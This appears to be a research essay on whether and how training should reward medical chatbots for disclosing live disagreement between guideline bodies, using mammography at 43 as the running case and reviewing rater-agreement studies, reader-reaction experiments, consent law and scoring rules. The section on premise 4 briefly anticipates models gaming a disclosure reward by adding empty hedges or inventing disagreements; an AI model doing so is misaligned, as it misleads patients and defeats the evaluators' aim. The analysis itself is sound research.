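| Throat cancer | Percentage agreement | Use of evidence 77.9%; clinical decision 77.6% | Patient's current state and whether the evidence is sufficient 69.3% |
| Maternal health | Weighted kappa | Correctness 0.45; fit with local conditions 0.37 | Communication 0.14 |
| Diabetes | ICC for one rater | Usefulness for action 0.324; empathy 0.324 | Clinical accuracy 0.087 |
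| Emergency triage | Exact agreement on a six-point scale | Avoiding jargon 90%; completeness 60% | Prudence 40%; triage advice 37.5%; diagnosis 25% |
| High blood pressure | ICC | Detail and clarity 0.56 | Safety 0.46; following guidelines 0.42 |

The figures use different measures, so they can be reliably compared only within a row. Raters did not always agree more about how an answer was written than about its medical content. Raters of the maternal health answers agreed much more on correctness than on communication, while raters of the diabetes replies agreed least on clinical accuracy. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) also found poor agreement on whether a video consultation had explained things clearly.

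Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that uncertainty is not easy to label. Their experts agreed least on the criteria that included whether the evidence was sufficient for a decision. In the triage study, prudence also had the lowest share of marks within one point of each other, at 75 percent. Judging whether an answer shows the right amount of caution may therefore be as hard for a rater as choosing a treatment.

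Raters seem to agree more when they are asked a definite question about a particular answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians reached an alpha of about 0.60 on whether answers were correct, but only 0.21 on how difficult the questions were. A disclosure criterion can also be definite. For example, "states that the American College of Physicians advises a discussion at 43" requires less judgement than "conveys an appropriate level of uncertainty".

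Even so, raters can disagree about what an answer says. Two AcuityBench researchers read 132 chatbot answers and labelled how urgent each one made the situation sound. One researcher found 15 answers too unclear to label, while the other found only one. They agreed on 73.3 percent of the answers they both labelled.

*ClinConsensus* points to a similar problem. Two groups of physicians marked the same answers from 11 models on 82,500 criteria. Their agreement ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across models, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights met and unmet criteria equally. Answers with low agreement often sounded plausible but did not state an emergency threshold or decision point. Raters could also disagree about a disclosure like "Some experts would wait", so a rubric should state whether a disclosure has to name the guideline body.

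### The closest existing measures of disclosure

DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging health information, already covers part of what disclosure requires. According to *Evaluation of the quality and accuracy of breast cancer knowledge*, it includes questions on whether the information is balanced, refers to areas of uncertainty, and makes clear that there may be more than one treatment choice.

Raters in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* agreed more closely on DISCERN scores for answers about kidney disease (single-rater ICC 0.841) than on accuracy (0.647). But *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, on vitamin D deficiency in children, found similar single-rater ICCs for DISCERN (0.893) and accuracy (0.901).

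The total DISCERN score also covers things like clear aims and sources, so raters could agree on the total while disagreeing on the questions about uncertainty. Medical training may not improve agreement. *Translating and Adapting the DISCERN Instrument Into a Simplified Chinese Version* compares validations in several languages, with kappas from 0.53 to 0.85, and suggests that raters with more medical expertise tended to agree less.

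Doctors can often agree on whether an answer contains a caution. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, two doctors rated disclaimers and advice to see a doctor in answers from four models, with a weighted kappa of 0.58 to 0.76. But an empty hedge such as "ask your doctor" is also advice to see a doctor, so the result does not show that doctors would agree on which answers disclose a real dispute.

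Outside medicine, *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) tested whether people could rate how neutrally an answer treats a contested topic. The researchers trained 14 raters, and three to five of them scored each answer from 0 to 5. Most scores were within half a point of the average for that answer. Each average included the score being compared with it, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it was. The result still suggests that trained raters can score neutrality consistently.

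High agreement can also come from giving raters a single text to follow. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers marked 900 answers to questions drawn from one German guideline on mouth cancer. The ICC for accuracy was 0.959, compared with 0.42 for following guidelines in the blood pressure study. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but one possible reason for the gap is that reviewers of the blood pressure plans had several guidelines in mind. Scoring mammography answers against a single guideline could raise agreement in the same way, even though it can reward answers that ignore the conflict between guidelines.

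### Can raters label disclosure more reliably than treatment?

The evidence makes it plausible that raters would agree on a narrow label, such as whether an answer names the bodies that disagree and reports their advice correctly. The HealthBench results suggest that medical uncertainty need not make answers harder to mark, and raters can check answers against the published guidelines. Nobody has measured agreement on this label, so the main reason to expect it is that the task is simple.

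Broader labels have less support. The throat cancer and triage studies suggest that raters would often disagree on whether an answer gives each side the right weight or sounds cautious enough. For a resolving answer, they would also have to judge whether its argument suits the patient, which brings back part of the disagreement about treatment.

None of these studies had the same doctors judge both the treatment and the disclosure on the same questions. At St. Gallen, for example, specialists voted on disputed treatments but did not rate descriptions of the dispute. A gap between one study's kappa for treatment and another's for disclosure could therefore partly reflect different doctors, patients and scales, so it wouldn't show whether doctors agree more about treatment or disclosure.

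### The missing experiment

A direct test could use 40 questions about unresolved disagreements and 20 settled questions as controls, each with a full description of the patient. It could follow Chen's test for ARCagent, which also mixes questions about guideline conflicts with questions that don't call for mentioning one.

For each live disagreement, the researchers would write several answers of similar length and tone:

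- a reporting answer;
- two resolving answers, one for each side;
- two ignoring answers, one for each side;
- an empty hedge;
- an answer that names both bodies but gets one position wrong, for example by stating that the USPSTF recommends yearly mammograms.

For each settled question, they would write one plain answer and one that falsely claims experts disagree. About half of all the answers should accurately disclose expert disagreement, because kappa is hard to interpret when raters give nearly every answer the same mark.

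At least five practising doctors should mark each answer, and none should belong to the research team. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the author and one clinician agreed on 47 of 50 answers, a kappa of 0.88, but the two clinicians who were independent of the author reached a kappa of only 0.47 with each other.

The researchers would recruit doctors from both sides of each dispute. Before seeing any AI answers, each doctor would record what she would advise the patient. She would then answer yes or no to two questions about each AI answer: whether she endorses its treatment advice, and whether it correctly reports which bodies disagree and what each recommends. Reporting answers and empty hedges advise no treatment, so the researchers would compare the doctors' agreement on the two questions only for answers that advise one.

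The researchers should also check whether doctors' own treatment preferences affect their marks for disclosure. A doctor who would screen the 43-year-old might mark a resolving answer as inaccurate because it favours waiting. If doctors on opposite sides agree about disclosure nearly as often as doctors on the same side, their treatment preferences are not distorting the marks. If they agree much less often, the marks partly reflect which treatment each doctor prefers.

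Half of the doctors could mark the answers with the relevant guideline passages and half from memory. This would show how much agreement depends on having the text, which matters because many doctors do not know the current recommendations well. Asking each doctor to mark some answers again a few weeks later would show how much of the disagreement comes from doctors being inconsistent with themselves.

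The doctors could also score how well each answer expresses uncertainty, using the scale in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026). The scale gives 2 out of 5 to a generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor", and 5 to an answer that separates settled from unresolved conclusions and explains where the uncertainty comes from. Comparing agreement on these scores with agreement on the yes-or-no marks would show whether raters agree less when the label requires more judgement.

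Finally, the doctors should choose the better of two answers, since developers often train reward models on such choices. They might all agree that only the reporting answer discloses the dispute, yet still prefer the ignoring answer because it tells the woman what to do.

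## The argument for rewarding disclosure, and the objections

The case for rewarding answers that disclose a live disagreement has four premises:

1. If training rewards one side's answer to a contested question, the model learns the guideline that the raters or rubric writers prefer.
2. When a team labels the question, no available evidence settles which body is right.
3. Readers are better served by knowing about the dispute.
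4. Raters can check a disclosure more reliably than they can judge the treatment.

Therefore, disclosure should earn reward.

Premises 1 and 2 explain why a developer should not reward one side. They alone don't justify rewarding disclosure, because the developer could leave contested questions out of training instead. Premise 3 has to provide that justification, and premise 4 makes the reward workable.

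### Premise 1: a one-sided reward teaches one guideline

A rubric that gives points only for recommending a mammogram at age 43 makes an AI more likely to recommend one and less likely to suggest a discussion first. If raters split evenly, their choices would favour neither answer, so the premise holds only where the scores favour one.

Clinicians who write grading criteria probably often take them from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a test for which clinicians wrote 1,135 grading criteria. About 86 percent of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions came directly from a passage in a guideline or similar document. Doctors' care follows guidelines only about 55 to 60 percent of the time. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that doctors rely on documents more when they write criteria than when they treat patients. A rubric writer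 who consults only one guideline will pass its advice on to the model.

A developer could answer that it has chosen a national standard openly. It might announce that it grades answers for British users against NICE guidelines, as *ClinConsensus* puts Chinese guidelines first. This would help raters know what to check and critics know whose advice the model follows, and a patient in Manchester will probably get the treatment NICE recommends anyway.

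But a woman who reads the answer "At 43 you should have a mammogram every two years" does not see a policy on the developer's website. Adding "according to the USPSTF" would tell her whose advice it is, but not that anyone disagrees. The United States also has no single standard to adopt, because the USPSTF and the American College of Physicians (ACP) both advise the whole country.

An openly chosen text can also be wrong about a patient. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a test question about a real woman whose pancreatitis cleared up after she took ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis. When they had Google's Gemini check the answer options against the drug's official label, which was never meant to cover every use, it accepted "ineffective" as correct. Once they added the published case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty".

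A declared national default is still useful as a starting point for a resolving answer when the patient has stated no preference.

### Premise 2: no available evidence settles the dispute

A developer could follow the body with the best methods, but this would narrow only some disputes. The ACP left out the radiologists' recommendations because no systematic review supported them. The USPSTF and the Canadian task force both used evidence reviews and computer models, yet the USPSTF starts routine screening at 40 and the Canadian draft starts at 50.

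Kaul and Khurshid go further and would rely more on patient outcomes than on any guideline. They found that 702 of 789 studies testing language models on treatment used guidelines or human opinion as the standard, and only 16 offered a reusable test based on real outcomes. They would test how well models predict the results of randomised trials. In their view, AI should help resolve medical controversies instead of passing them on, so rewarding a model for describing a controversy accurately could seem too modest a goal.

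Outcome data could resolve some questions fairly soon. Trials of blood pressure targets track heart attacks and strokes over a few years, and two large ones have reported results since the American Academy of Family Physicians set its target. If a model predicted the results of such trials well, a developer would have a good reason to favour the target that the model supported.

Mammography is harder because the guideline bodies already have outcome data, from trials and cohort studies, and disagree about which to trust. A model trained on patient records would share the cohort studies' bias towards healthier women. Records also can't show which cancers were overdiagnosed, because a woman whose cancer was harmless looks the same in them as one whose treatment worked. Kaul and Khurshid count mammography among the screening tests that proved less worthwhile in trials than expected. A developer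 who adopted that view would be taking a side in the dispute.

Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that trials estimate average effects and may enrol unrepresentative patients. Even perfect data would not show how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one death, because that part of the dispute is about values.

Premise 2 therefore needs checking for each question. If the evidence settles which treatment is best, the reward should go to the correct answer. If it doesn't, Kaul and Khurshid's position still allows people to judge the answer. They accept people as the final judges of qualities such as empathy and ethical alignment, and openness about a dispute is plausibly another such quality.

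### Premise 3: how readers react to conflicting advice

There is substantial evidence against premise 3. Nagler, Yzer and Rothman (2018), in *Effects of Media Exposure to Conflicting Information About Mammography*, gave 1,474 American women aged 35 to 55 a news story with no, low, medium or high conflict about mammograms. Women who read about more conflict reacted more negatively to the story and were more confused about cancer prevention advice. They also felt more backlash against that advice and the research behind it, and were more ambivalent about mammograms and other cancer screening.

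Seeing conflicting health information can also make people less receptive to advice that nobody disputes. In *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information on Responses* (Nagler, Vogel and colleagues, 2021), nearly 3,000 American adults saw news stories and social media posts on six health topics, twice over a month. Some saw versions that featured conflict, and others saw versions without it. At least a week later, they judged advertisements for fruit and vegetables, exercise and colorectal cancer screening. Those who had seen conflict resisted the advertisements more and thought less of the behaviours they promoted. The University of Minnesota's *Prior exposure to conflicting health information reduces people's receptivity to messages* (2021) attributes most of this effect to backlash.

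Across many experiments the average effect is smaller. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 68 experiments with 38,947 people. Most of the harmful effects came from experiments that presented uncertainty as disagreement, and presenting it that way never had a positive effect. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that disclosing disagreement worsened attitudes slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations (d = −0.12), but did not affect credibility. With an effect this small, if you compared a random person who read about disagreement with a random person who didn't, the first would have the less favourable attitude only about 53 percent of the time.

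Gustafson and Rice count any fall in belief in a message, or in willingness to follow it, as a negative effect. This makes sense for advice about exercise, but less sense for contested advice. A woman of 43 who becomes less sure that she needs a mammogram after learning of the ACP's position may understand her situation better. The loss of interest in exercise and vegetables cannot be defended this way, and it is the most worrying result for anyone who wants chatbots to disclose disputes routinely.

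Many readers will hear about the dispute anyway. *Conflicting health information* reports that roughly 50 to 75 percent of patients perceive conflicting information about cancer-screening guidelines. A reader who first got a one-sided answer might then feel misled.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on 328 British adults in November 2020. One group read a government announcement that a COVID-19 vaccine was 60 percent effective. The other read that it was 50 to 70 percent effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. At first, the groups trusted the speaker equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. Both then learned that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40 percent. Trust and willingness fell in both groups, but further among people who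 had read the confident announcement (d = 0.34 for each).

This is the best evidence that hiding uncertainty can backfire, although the uncertainty was a range of numbers from one speaker rather than a dispute between medical bodies. The benefit of disclosure also depends on people finding out about the disagreement some other way. In the focus groups for *Awareness of and reactions to mammography controversy among immigrant women*, only one woman said she had heard of the dispute, and only after prompting. A chatbot that ignored the dispute might never lose the trust of such readers. The reason to tell them is that the decision is theirs and the disagreement bears on it.

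Hearing both sides does not always leave people confused. In *The effect of conflicting versus consistent messaging on older women's support*, Schoenborn, Gollust and colleagues (2025) asked 3,809 American women aged 65 and over how far they supported an older woman's decision to stop having mammograms. On a seven-point scale, support averaged 2.68 among women who saw no messages and 4.17 among those who saw only messages in favour of stopping. Among women who saw a message for continuing and then one for stopping, it averaged 3.87. The message for continuing reduced the effect by only about a fifth, and few women reported confusion or distrust. The message for stopping always came last, which may have made it more persuasive.

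### What makes a disclosure easier to accept

People seem to dislike disagreement more than vagueness. Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, described a new medicine to British and American adults. In one version, two sources each estimated that it helped 30 to 70 percent of patients. In the other, one source said 30 percent and the other said 70. Participants rated the sources' credibility from 0 to 100. In an experiment with 195 people, the researchers also varied the sources' occupation:

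| Sources | Both give the same vague range | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation not stated | 49 | 38 |
| Doctors | 62 | 51 |
| Politicians | 41 | 26 |

Disagreement lowered credibility in every row, but disagreeing doctors were still about as credible as vague sources with no stated occupation. This is a reason to name the medical bodies and explain what they are instead of giving an empty hedge. It does not show that naming them removes the loss of credibility from disagreement, because doctors who agreed on a vague range still scored higher.

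Readers may also need to know why the guideline bodies differ. Research described in *Why do scientists disagree?* found that less educated people more often blamed scientific disputes on incompetence, while more educated people pointed to the complexity of the subject or to bias. An answer about mammograms can discourage readers from assuming incompetence by saying that the bodies trust different kinds of studies and weigh false alarms differently.

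A more general explanation of how scientific discovery works can also help. In an experiment with 1,604 American adults, *Sustaining positive perceptions of science in the face of conflicting health information* (2023) found that people who first read such an explanation argued less against the science in conflicting health stories.

### Experiments with AI answers

None of these experiments used a chatbot, and the studies that did use one have tested other kinds of disclosure. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects on 500 people of a standard disclaimer and detailed information about the risks of AI. The detailed information lowered trust in AI for health questions (d = −0.45) but did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on it. Confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among those who enjoy analytical thinking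 less.

These warnings were about the chatbot, so they could not help anyone decide about a mammogram. A disclosure that gives the ACP's position and its reasons might do better, because readers can use that information to decide. But it could also share the same weakness and mainly help readers who are comfortable weighing arguments.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a balanced chatbot more than one that opposed their opinion, with average scores of 5.49 and 4.56. A chatbot that reinforced their opinion scored 5.17. The setting was online discussion rather than medical advice, but the result slightly supports disclosure, because an answer that ignores expert disagreement will take a side that some readers oppose.

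Batteux and colleagues' design would suit a direct test. Researchers could ask a chatbot about mammograms on behalf of women in their forties, give each woman a reporting, resolving, ignoring or emptily hedged answer, and later show her a leaflet from an organisation whose advice the answer had not followed. They could measure trust in the chatbot, understanding of the dispute, and whether each woman's choice fitted what she had said about false alarms and late diagnosis. They should also show everyone an advertisement for exercise, to check for the spread that Nagler and colleagues found. Until someone runs such a test, premise 3 rests partly on the ethical claim that people should know about a dispute over their own care.

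### False balance

False balance means presenting a poorly supported view as equal to a well-supported one. Gustafson and Rice describe experiments in which messages about uncertainty over vaccine safety made people doubt that vaccines were safe and think scientists were more divided. A model rewarded whenever it mentioned disagreement could have the same effect on a great many readers.

The reward should therefore apply only to questions that pass the checks for a live disagreement. An answer would earn nothing for presenting the president's order on childhood vaccines as a second expert view. But this makes accurate labels more important, because training will reward false balance on any settled question that labellers mark as live.

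Readers can discount a weak dissenter if they know who is dissenting. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, ran three experiments with 320 people in total. Participants read about a scientist's claim and someone who disputed it, and they trusted the scientist more when the other person lacked relevant expertise. Readers can't make this judgement from a phrase such as "some experts disagree", because it doesn't identify the dissenters or their fields.

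An answer can also misrepresent a real dispute. "Some bodies recommend mammograms and others don't" would hide that the USPSTF and the ACP agree on screening every two years from ages 50 to 74. It helps to mention where most bodies stand, but a count can mislead. The American Academy of Family Physicians endorsed the USPSTF's recommendation, so listing both doesn't add a separate review of the evidence. Whether the ACP looks isolated also depends on which countries the list includes. A short account of what the bodies agree on, where they disagree and why is more informative than a count.

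### When the patient wanted advice

A woman who asks whether to have a mammogram may feel that a list of positions avoids her question. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared two chatbots, Verity and Max. Some found Verity's advice to rest "too passive" and thought that a consultation without a prescription had little value. Max was preferred in at least two of three comparisons by 54 percent of participants, which was not a statistically significant majority, but people with less education clearly favoured it. The study suggests that some patients will rate an answer lower if it does not tell them what to do, although it was about rest and prescriptions, not guideline conflicts.

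Leaving the choice to patients can also be a way to avoid explaining it to them. Some of the 18 primary care providers interviewed for *Perceived guideline clarity impacts guideline-concordant care for breast cancer screening* deferred to patients' preferences without an informed discussion. Interviewees who knew little about screening often did not give women full information on its benefits and harms. An AI answer that names two disagreeing bodies without explaining the disagreement would leave the reader in much the same position.

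A resolving answer can address this complaint because it discloses the dispute and still gives advice. For a woman who dreads false alarms, it might read: "The USPSTF recommends screening from 40, and the ACP recommends deciding with your doctor. You said a false alarm would trouble you more than a small extra risk of finding a cancer late, so I would wait for now and reconsider next year." The answer gives its reason, so she can correct the chatbot if it has misjudged what matters to her.

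This works only if the chatbot has some information about her preferences. If she has not mentioned any, it can ask, or give the national default and say that it is doing so. Otherwise, a resolving answer could recommend whichever guideline the model is biased towards every time. The recommendation would also usually come last, and in Schoenborn and colleagues' experiment the message that came last was more persuasive.

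Putting the facts first may limit this influence. A German experiment, *Can facts trump unconditional trust?*, gave people evidence-based information about cancer screening before they heard a doctor's recommendation that the evidence did not support. This more than halved the recommendation's influence on their choice. A resolving answer could give the numbers of deaths averted and false alarms before its advice.

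### The comparison with medical consent

Consent law requires doctors to tell patients about alternatives, so it looks like a precedent for disclosure. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a woman with diabetes whose obstetrician had not told her there was a risk of about 9 to 10 percent that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. A caesarean would have avoided that risk. Her son was born with severe disabilities. The court ruled that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of reasonable alternative treatments. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would.

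This supports telling the 43-year-old woman that she could wait and how likely a false alarm is if she does not, but it does not require telling her which organizations hold which view.

The court narrowed the duty in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A man had died of a cardiac arrest after a cardiologist decided not to offer him anti-inflammatory drugs for a suspected inflammation around his heart. His family argued that she should have discussed the drugs with him. The court ruled that doctors may use their professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. It gave the example of a doctor who considers ten possible treatments and judges four reasonable. That doctor must discuss those four and the option of no treatment, but can leave out the other six, even if other responsible doctors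 would offer them.

British law therefore allows doctors to leave some professional disagreements unmentioned. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports an oncologist's view that only one of two disputed drug combinations is reasonable, she need not mention the other, even if half of an expert panel would choose it. An argument for disclosure that cites *Montgomery* should also address *McCulloch*.

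The comparison with chatbots fails in other ways. The court trusted doctors to narrow the options because they are trained, can examine the patient and are answerable for negligence. A chatbot typically has only what the user has typed, so it has less justification for leaving out an option that a qualified body recommends. But the user will usually see a doctor before any treatment, and that doctor still has a duty to discuss the alternatives. Consent law also sets a minimum that a doctor must meet to avoid liability, while a reward ranks answers that may all be acceptable.

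American advice to doctors comes closer to disclosure. Health Imaging's *Conflicting breast cancer screening guidelines* reports that Allen Kachalia and Michelle Mello, then at the Harvard School of Public Health, suggested that doctors tell patients that the guidelines conflict and that there is no single right answer. They also advised doctors to record the reasons for their recommendation. They gave this advice partly to protect doctors from malpractice claims, but a patient would learn much the same from this conversation as from a good resolving answer.

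### Premise 4: raters can check a disclosure

Premise 4 is plausible for narrow questions, such as whether an answer states the ACP's position correctly, but nobody has tested whether doctors agree more about an answer's disclosure than about its treatment advice. Even if the premise is true, being easy to check doesn't make disclosure worth rewarding, since raters could also agree almost perfectly on an answer's length. The value of disclosure has to come from premise 3.

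If disclosure can be marked reliably, rewarding it could also draw attention away from errors that are harder to mark. In the head injury case in *AcuityBench*, a model explained the uncertainty well but gave advice that the reviewing physician rejected. A developer should therefore reward disclosure in addition to safety and accuracy, and should withhold the disclosure reward if the advice is dangerous, even when the dispute is well explained. The developer should also expect models to learn easier ways to earn the reward, such as adding empty hedges or inventing disagreements.

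## Ways to score an answer when guidelines disagree

A developer who wants to reward disclosure has to score each answer, and the scoring method can change how models rank. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares eight methods of scoring models on multiple-choice tests. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 came first under all eight, but GPT-4.1 ranked anywhere from 4th to 22nd and GPT-5.2 from 3rd to 22nd. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 both ranked highest under the same method. Without that method, GPT-4.1 still ranged from 11th to 22nd.

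Multiple-choice questions at least have an agreed correct option. When medical bodies disagree, the developer also has to decide what counts as correct. The 43-year-old woman's question can show how five scoring rules handle this. Suppose she tells the chatbot that she is at average risk and has no symptoms. She has no firm view about mammograms, but a false alarm would upset her badly. Here are five possible answers:

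| Kind of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Ignoring | "At 43 you should have a mammogram every two years." |
| Reporting | "Medical bodies differ here. The USPSTF recommends a mammogram every two years from 40. The American College of Physicians (ACP) advises women in their forties to weigh the benefits and harms with a doctor first. The ACP thinks the benefit at your age is small and uncertain, while the USPSTF thinks it is large enough to recommend screening." |
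| Resolving | The reporting answer, followed by: "You said a false alarm would upset you badly, and over a third of women screened every two years have one within ten years. Waiting carries a small extra risk of finding a cancer late, but I would wait for now and look at this again next year." |
| Empty hedge | "Guidelines vary on this, so ask your doctor what is right for you." |
| Misattributed positions | "Medical bodies differ here. The ACP recommends a mammogram every two years from 40, while the USPSTF leaves the decision to women in their forties." |

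The last answer swaps the two bodies' positions. Its description of the USPSTF's position was correct until April 2024, so a model relying on old text could easily produce it.

### Single-reference scoring

The simplest rule compares the answer with one chosen source:

score = 1 if the answer recommends the same course as the source, 0 if it recommends a different one

If answers are scored against the USPSTF's position, the answer that ignores the disagreement scores 1. The answer that resolves the disagreement scores 0 because it advises waiting, even though it states the USPSTF's position correctly and gives a reason for departing from it. If answers are scored against the ACP's position, the answer that ignores the disagreement scores 0, and the empty hedge might well score 1 because it sends the woman to a doctor.

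The reporting answer doesn't recommend a course of action, so the rule has nothing to compare. But training needs a score for every answer, and a developer who gave reporting answers a 0 would teach the model not to write them.

Using a grader model doesn't remove the problem. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and published the instructions for one of their graders, which were to assume that the reference answer was correct, though often incomplete, and to flag alternative approaches that did not fit it. If the reference answer followed the USPSTF, a grader with these instructions could flag an accurate sentence about the ACP.

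Warner and colleagues also noticed that some newer models had enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers, which they call both a benefit and an issue. This helps when the reference is wrong, but on a contested question, a grader that "corrects" the USPSTF's position may only be replacing it with the ACP's.

Single-reference scoring is still a good choice for questions on which the medical bodies agree. It is cheap, and raters can apply it consistently.

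### Accepting any listed body's position

A developer can avoid choosing between qualified bodies by accepting advice from any of them:

score = 1 if the answer recommends a course that at least one listed body supports, 0 if none does

The answer that ignores the disagreement scores 1 because it follows the USPSTF. The answer that resolves the disagreement also scores 1, because a woman who has weighed the benefits and harms may reasonably wait under the ACP's guidance. The empty hedge scores 1 too if the grader counts "ask your doctor" as the discussion that the ACP recommends.

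Under this rule, an answer no longer loses marks for following the other body, but it gains none for mentioning that the other body exists. An answer that tells every woman to have a mammogram can get full marks, and so can one that tells every woman to wait.

The rule also becomes weaker as the list grows. If the list included the American, British and European bodies, the rule would allow mammograms every year or every two years, or waiting until 45 or 50, so almost anything a chatbot might tell a 43-year-old would pass.

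Bergamaschi and colleagues use a narrower version of this idea. Their grader gives the top mark to a plan that matches the reference guidance, or to "an alternative but clinically appropriate choice", such as an equivalent drug from the same class. Suboptimal but safe plans get the next mark down. On 200 AI-written plans, the grader gave the same mark as physicians 89 percent of the time. Agreement could be lower on guideline conflicts, because a choice between two organizations with opposing advice is harder to judge than a swap of one drug for an equivalent.

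### Credit in proportion to expert votes

Medical educators use script concordance tests for situations in which experienced doctors may reasonably differ. Each question describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or action, and then adds new information. The examinee rates how the information changes the case for the proposal, from −2 (much weaker) to +2 (much stronger). For example, a question might propose a mammogram for a 43-year-old woman and then add that false alarms upset her badly.

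A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions individually, and their votes set the marks:

credit = votes for the chosen option ÷ votes for the most popular option

*Script Concordance Tests*, a guide for people who write these tests, gives an example in which 15 panel members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. An examinee gets 1 point (15/15) for picking −2, about 0.13 (2/15) for −1, about 0.07 (1/15) for 0, and nothing for an option that no panel member chose. The guide says this is the most common scoring method but that the best one is still debated. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, explain that rival methods reflect different ideas of what the test measures.

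The same formula can score treatment advice. Suppose 15 doctors hear about the 43-year-old woman. Nine would have her screened now, four would discuss the benefits and harms first, and two would wait. The ignoring answer scores 9/9 = 1, the empty hedge scores 4/9 = 0.44 because it sends her to a doctor, and the resolving answer scores 2/9 = 0.22 because it advises waiting.

Minority views now earn some credit, but the score still measures popularity. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, acknowledges that its scores show agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an external standard. That was reasonable for testing how closely trainees' judgement resembled that of specialists, but it is a problem when the specialists themselves disagree.

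Changing the panel shows why. The votes below are illustrative, but each specialty's votes lean toward its society's position. The American College of Radiology recommends yearly screening from age 40, and the ACP represents internists.

| Course | Mixed panel: votes | Credit | Radiologists: votes | Credit | Internists: votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram now | 9 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 3 | 0.38 |
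| Discuss first | 4 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.07 | 8 | 1 |
| Wait | 2 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |

When internists replace radiologists on the panel, the score for the answer that ignores the disagreement falls from 1 to 0.38 and the score for the empty hedge rises from 0.07 to 1, though neither answer has changed. The choice of panel therefore settles the dispute before any answer is marked.

Real panels often come from one specialty. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Quebec's radiation oncologists were both the reference panel and the most experienced group tested. This works for measuring how closely trainees think like radiation oncologists, but it can't show whether another specialty would disagree with the panel.

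Vote-based credit also discourages a model from representing minority views. With the mixed panel, a model that always advises a mammogram scores 1 every time. A model that gives each piece of advice as often as the doctors did would average only 0.75 (0.60 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.44 + 0.13 × 0.22). Training on this reward would therefore push a model towards the most popular advice, much as single-reference scoring would if that advice were the reference.

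Writers of script concordance tests may also leave out the most contested questions. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* removed questions on which the experts' answers varied too much. The disagreements that remain can be mild. *Assessing decision-making skills with the Script Concordance Test (SCT) in clinical neurology* illustrates the scoring with a question on which 12 of 16 experts chose +1 and four chose +2. All 16 thought the new information strengthened the case and differed only over how much, which is a smaller disagreement than one over whether to offer a mammogram.

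### What script concordance tests found about language models

In 2025, Liam McCoy and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* that tested language models on 750 script concordance questions. According to their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the questions came from ten collections covering several countries and specialties, and nine of the collections had not been public before. The researchers scored answers using the votes of expert panels. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who have finished their training.

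The preprint covered four models and the published study ten. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8 percent, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9 percent, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview at 52.1 percent. These figures are average credits, so 67.8 percent does not mean that o3 got about two thirds of the questions right. Models optimised for reasoning matched or outperformed students on several of the tests, but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

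The models were also overconfident. They chose the extreme ratings too often and failed to recognise when new information should change nothing. ICT&health's *Study* (2025) reports that they struggled with red herrings, trying to explain why irrelevant facts mattered when experienced doctors quickly dismiss them. Some tuning meant to make models more helpful made the overconfidence worse.

PcMED Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step might make it less flexible under uncertainty. The scores only partly support this. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, beat several reasoning models, but o3, which is one, came first.

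These scores are out of date because newer models have replaced all of those tested. Warner and colleagues included the same 750 questions in their 2026 benchmark, but their overall ranking combines them with 18 other tests, so Gemini 3 Pro Preview's first place does not show that it was best at judging uncertainty.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports more specific results for somewhat newer models. It uses 194 cases written from real emergency room notes, in which evidence arrives in stages. At each stage, a model rated how the new evidence changed the likelihood of a diagnosis, on the same scale from −2 to +2. Two emergency physicians rated every stage, and a third settled their disagreements.

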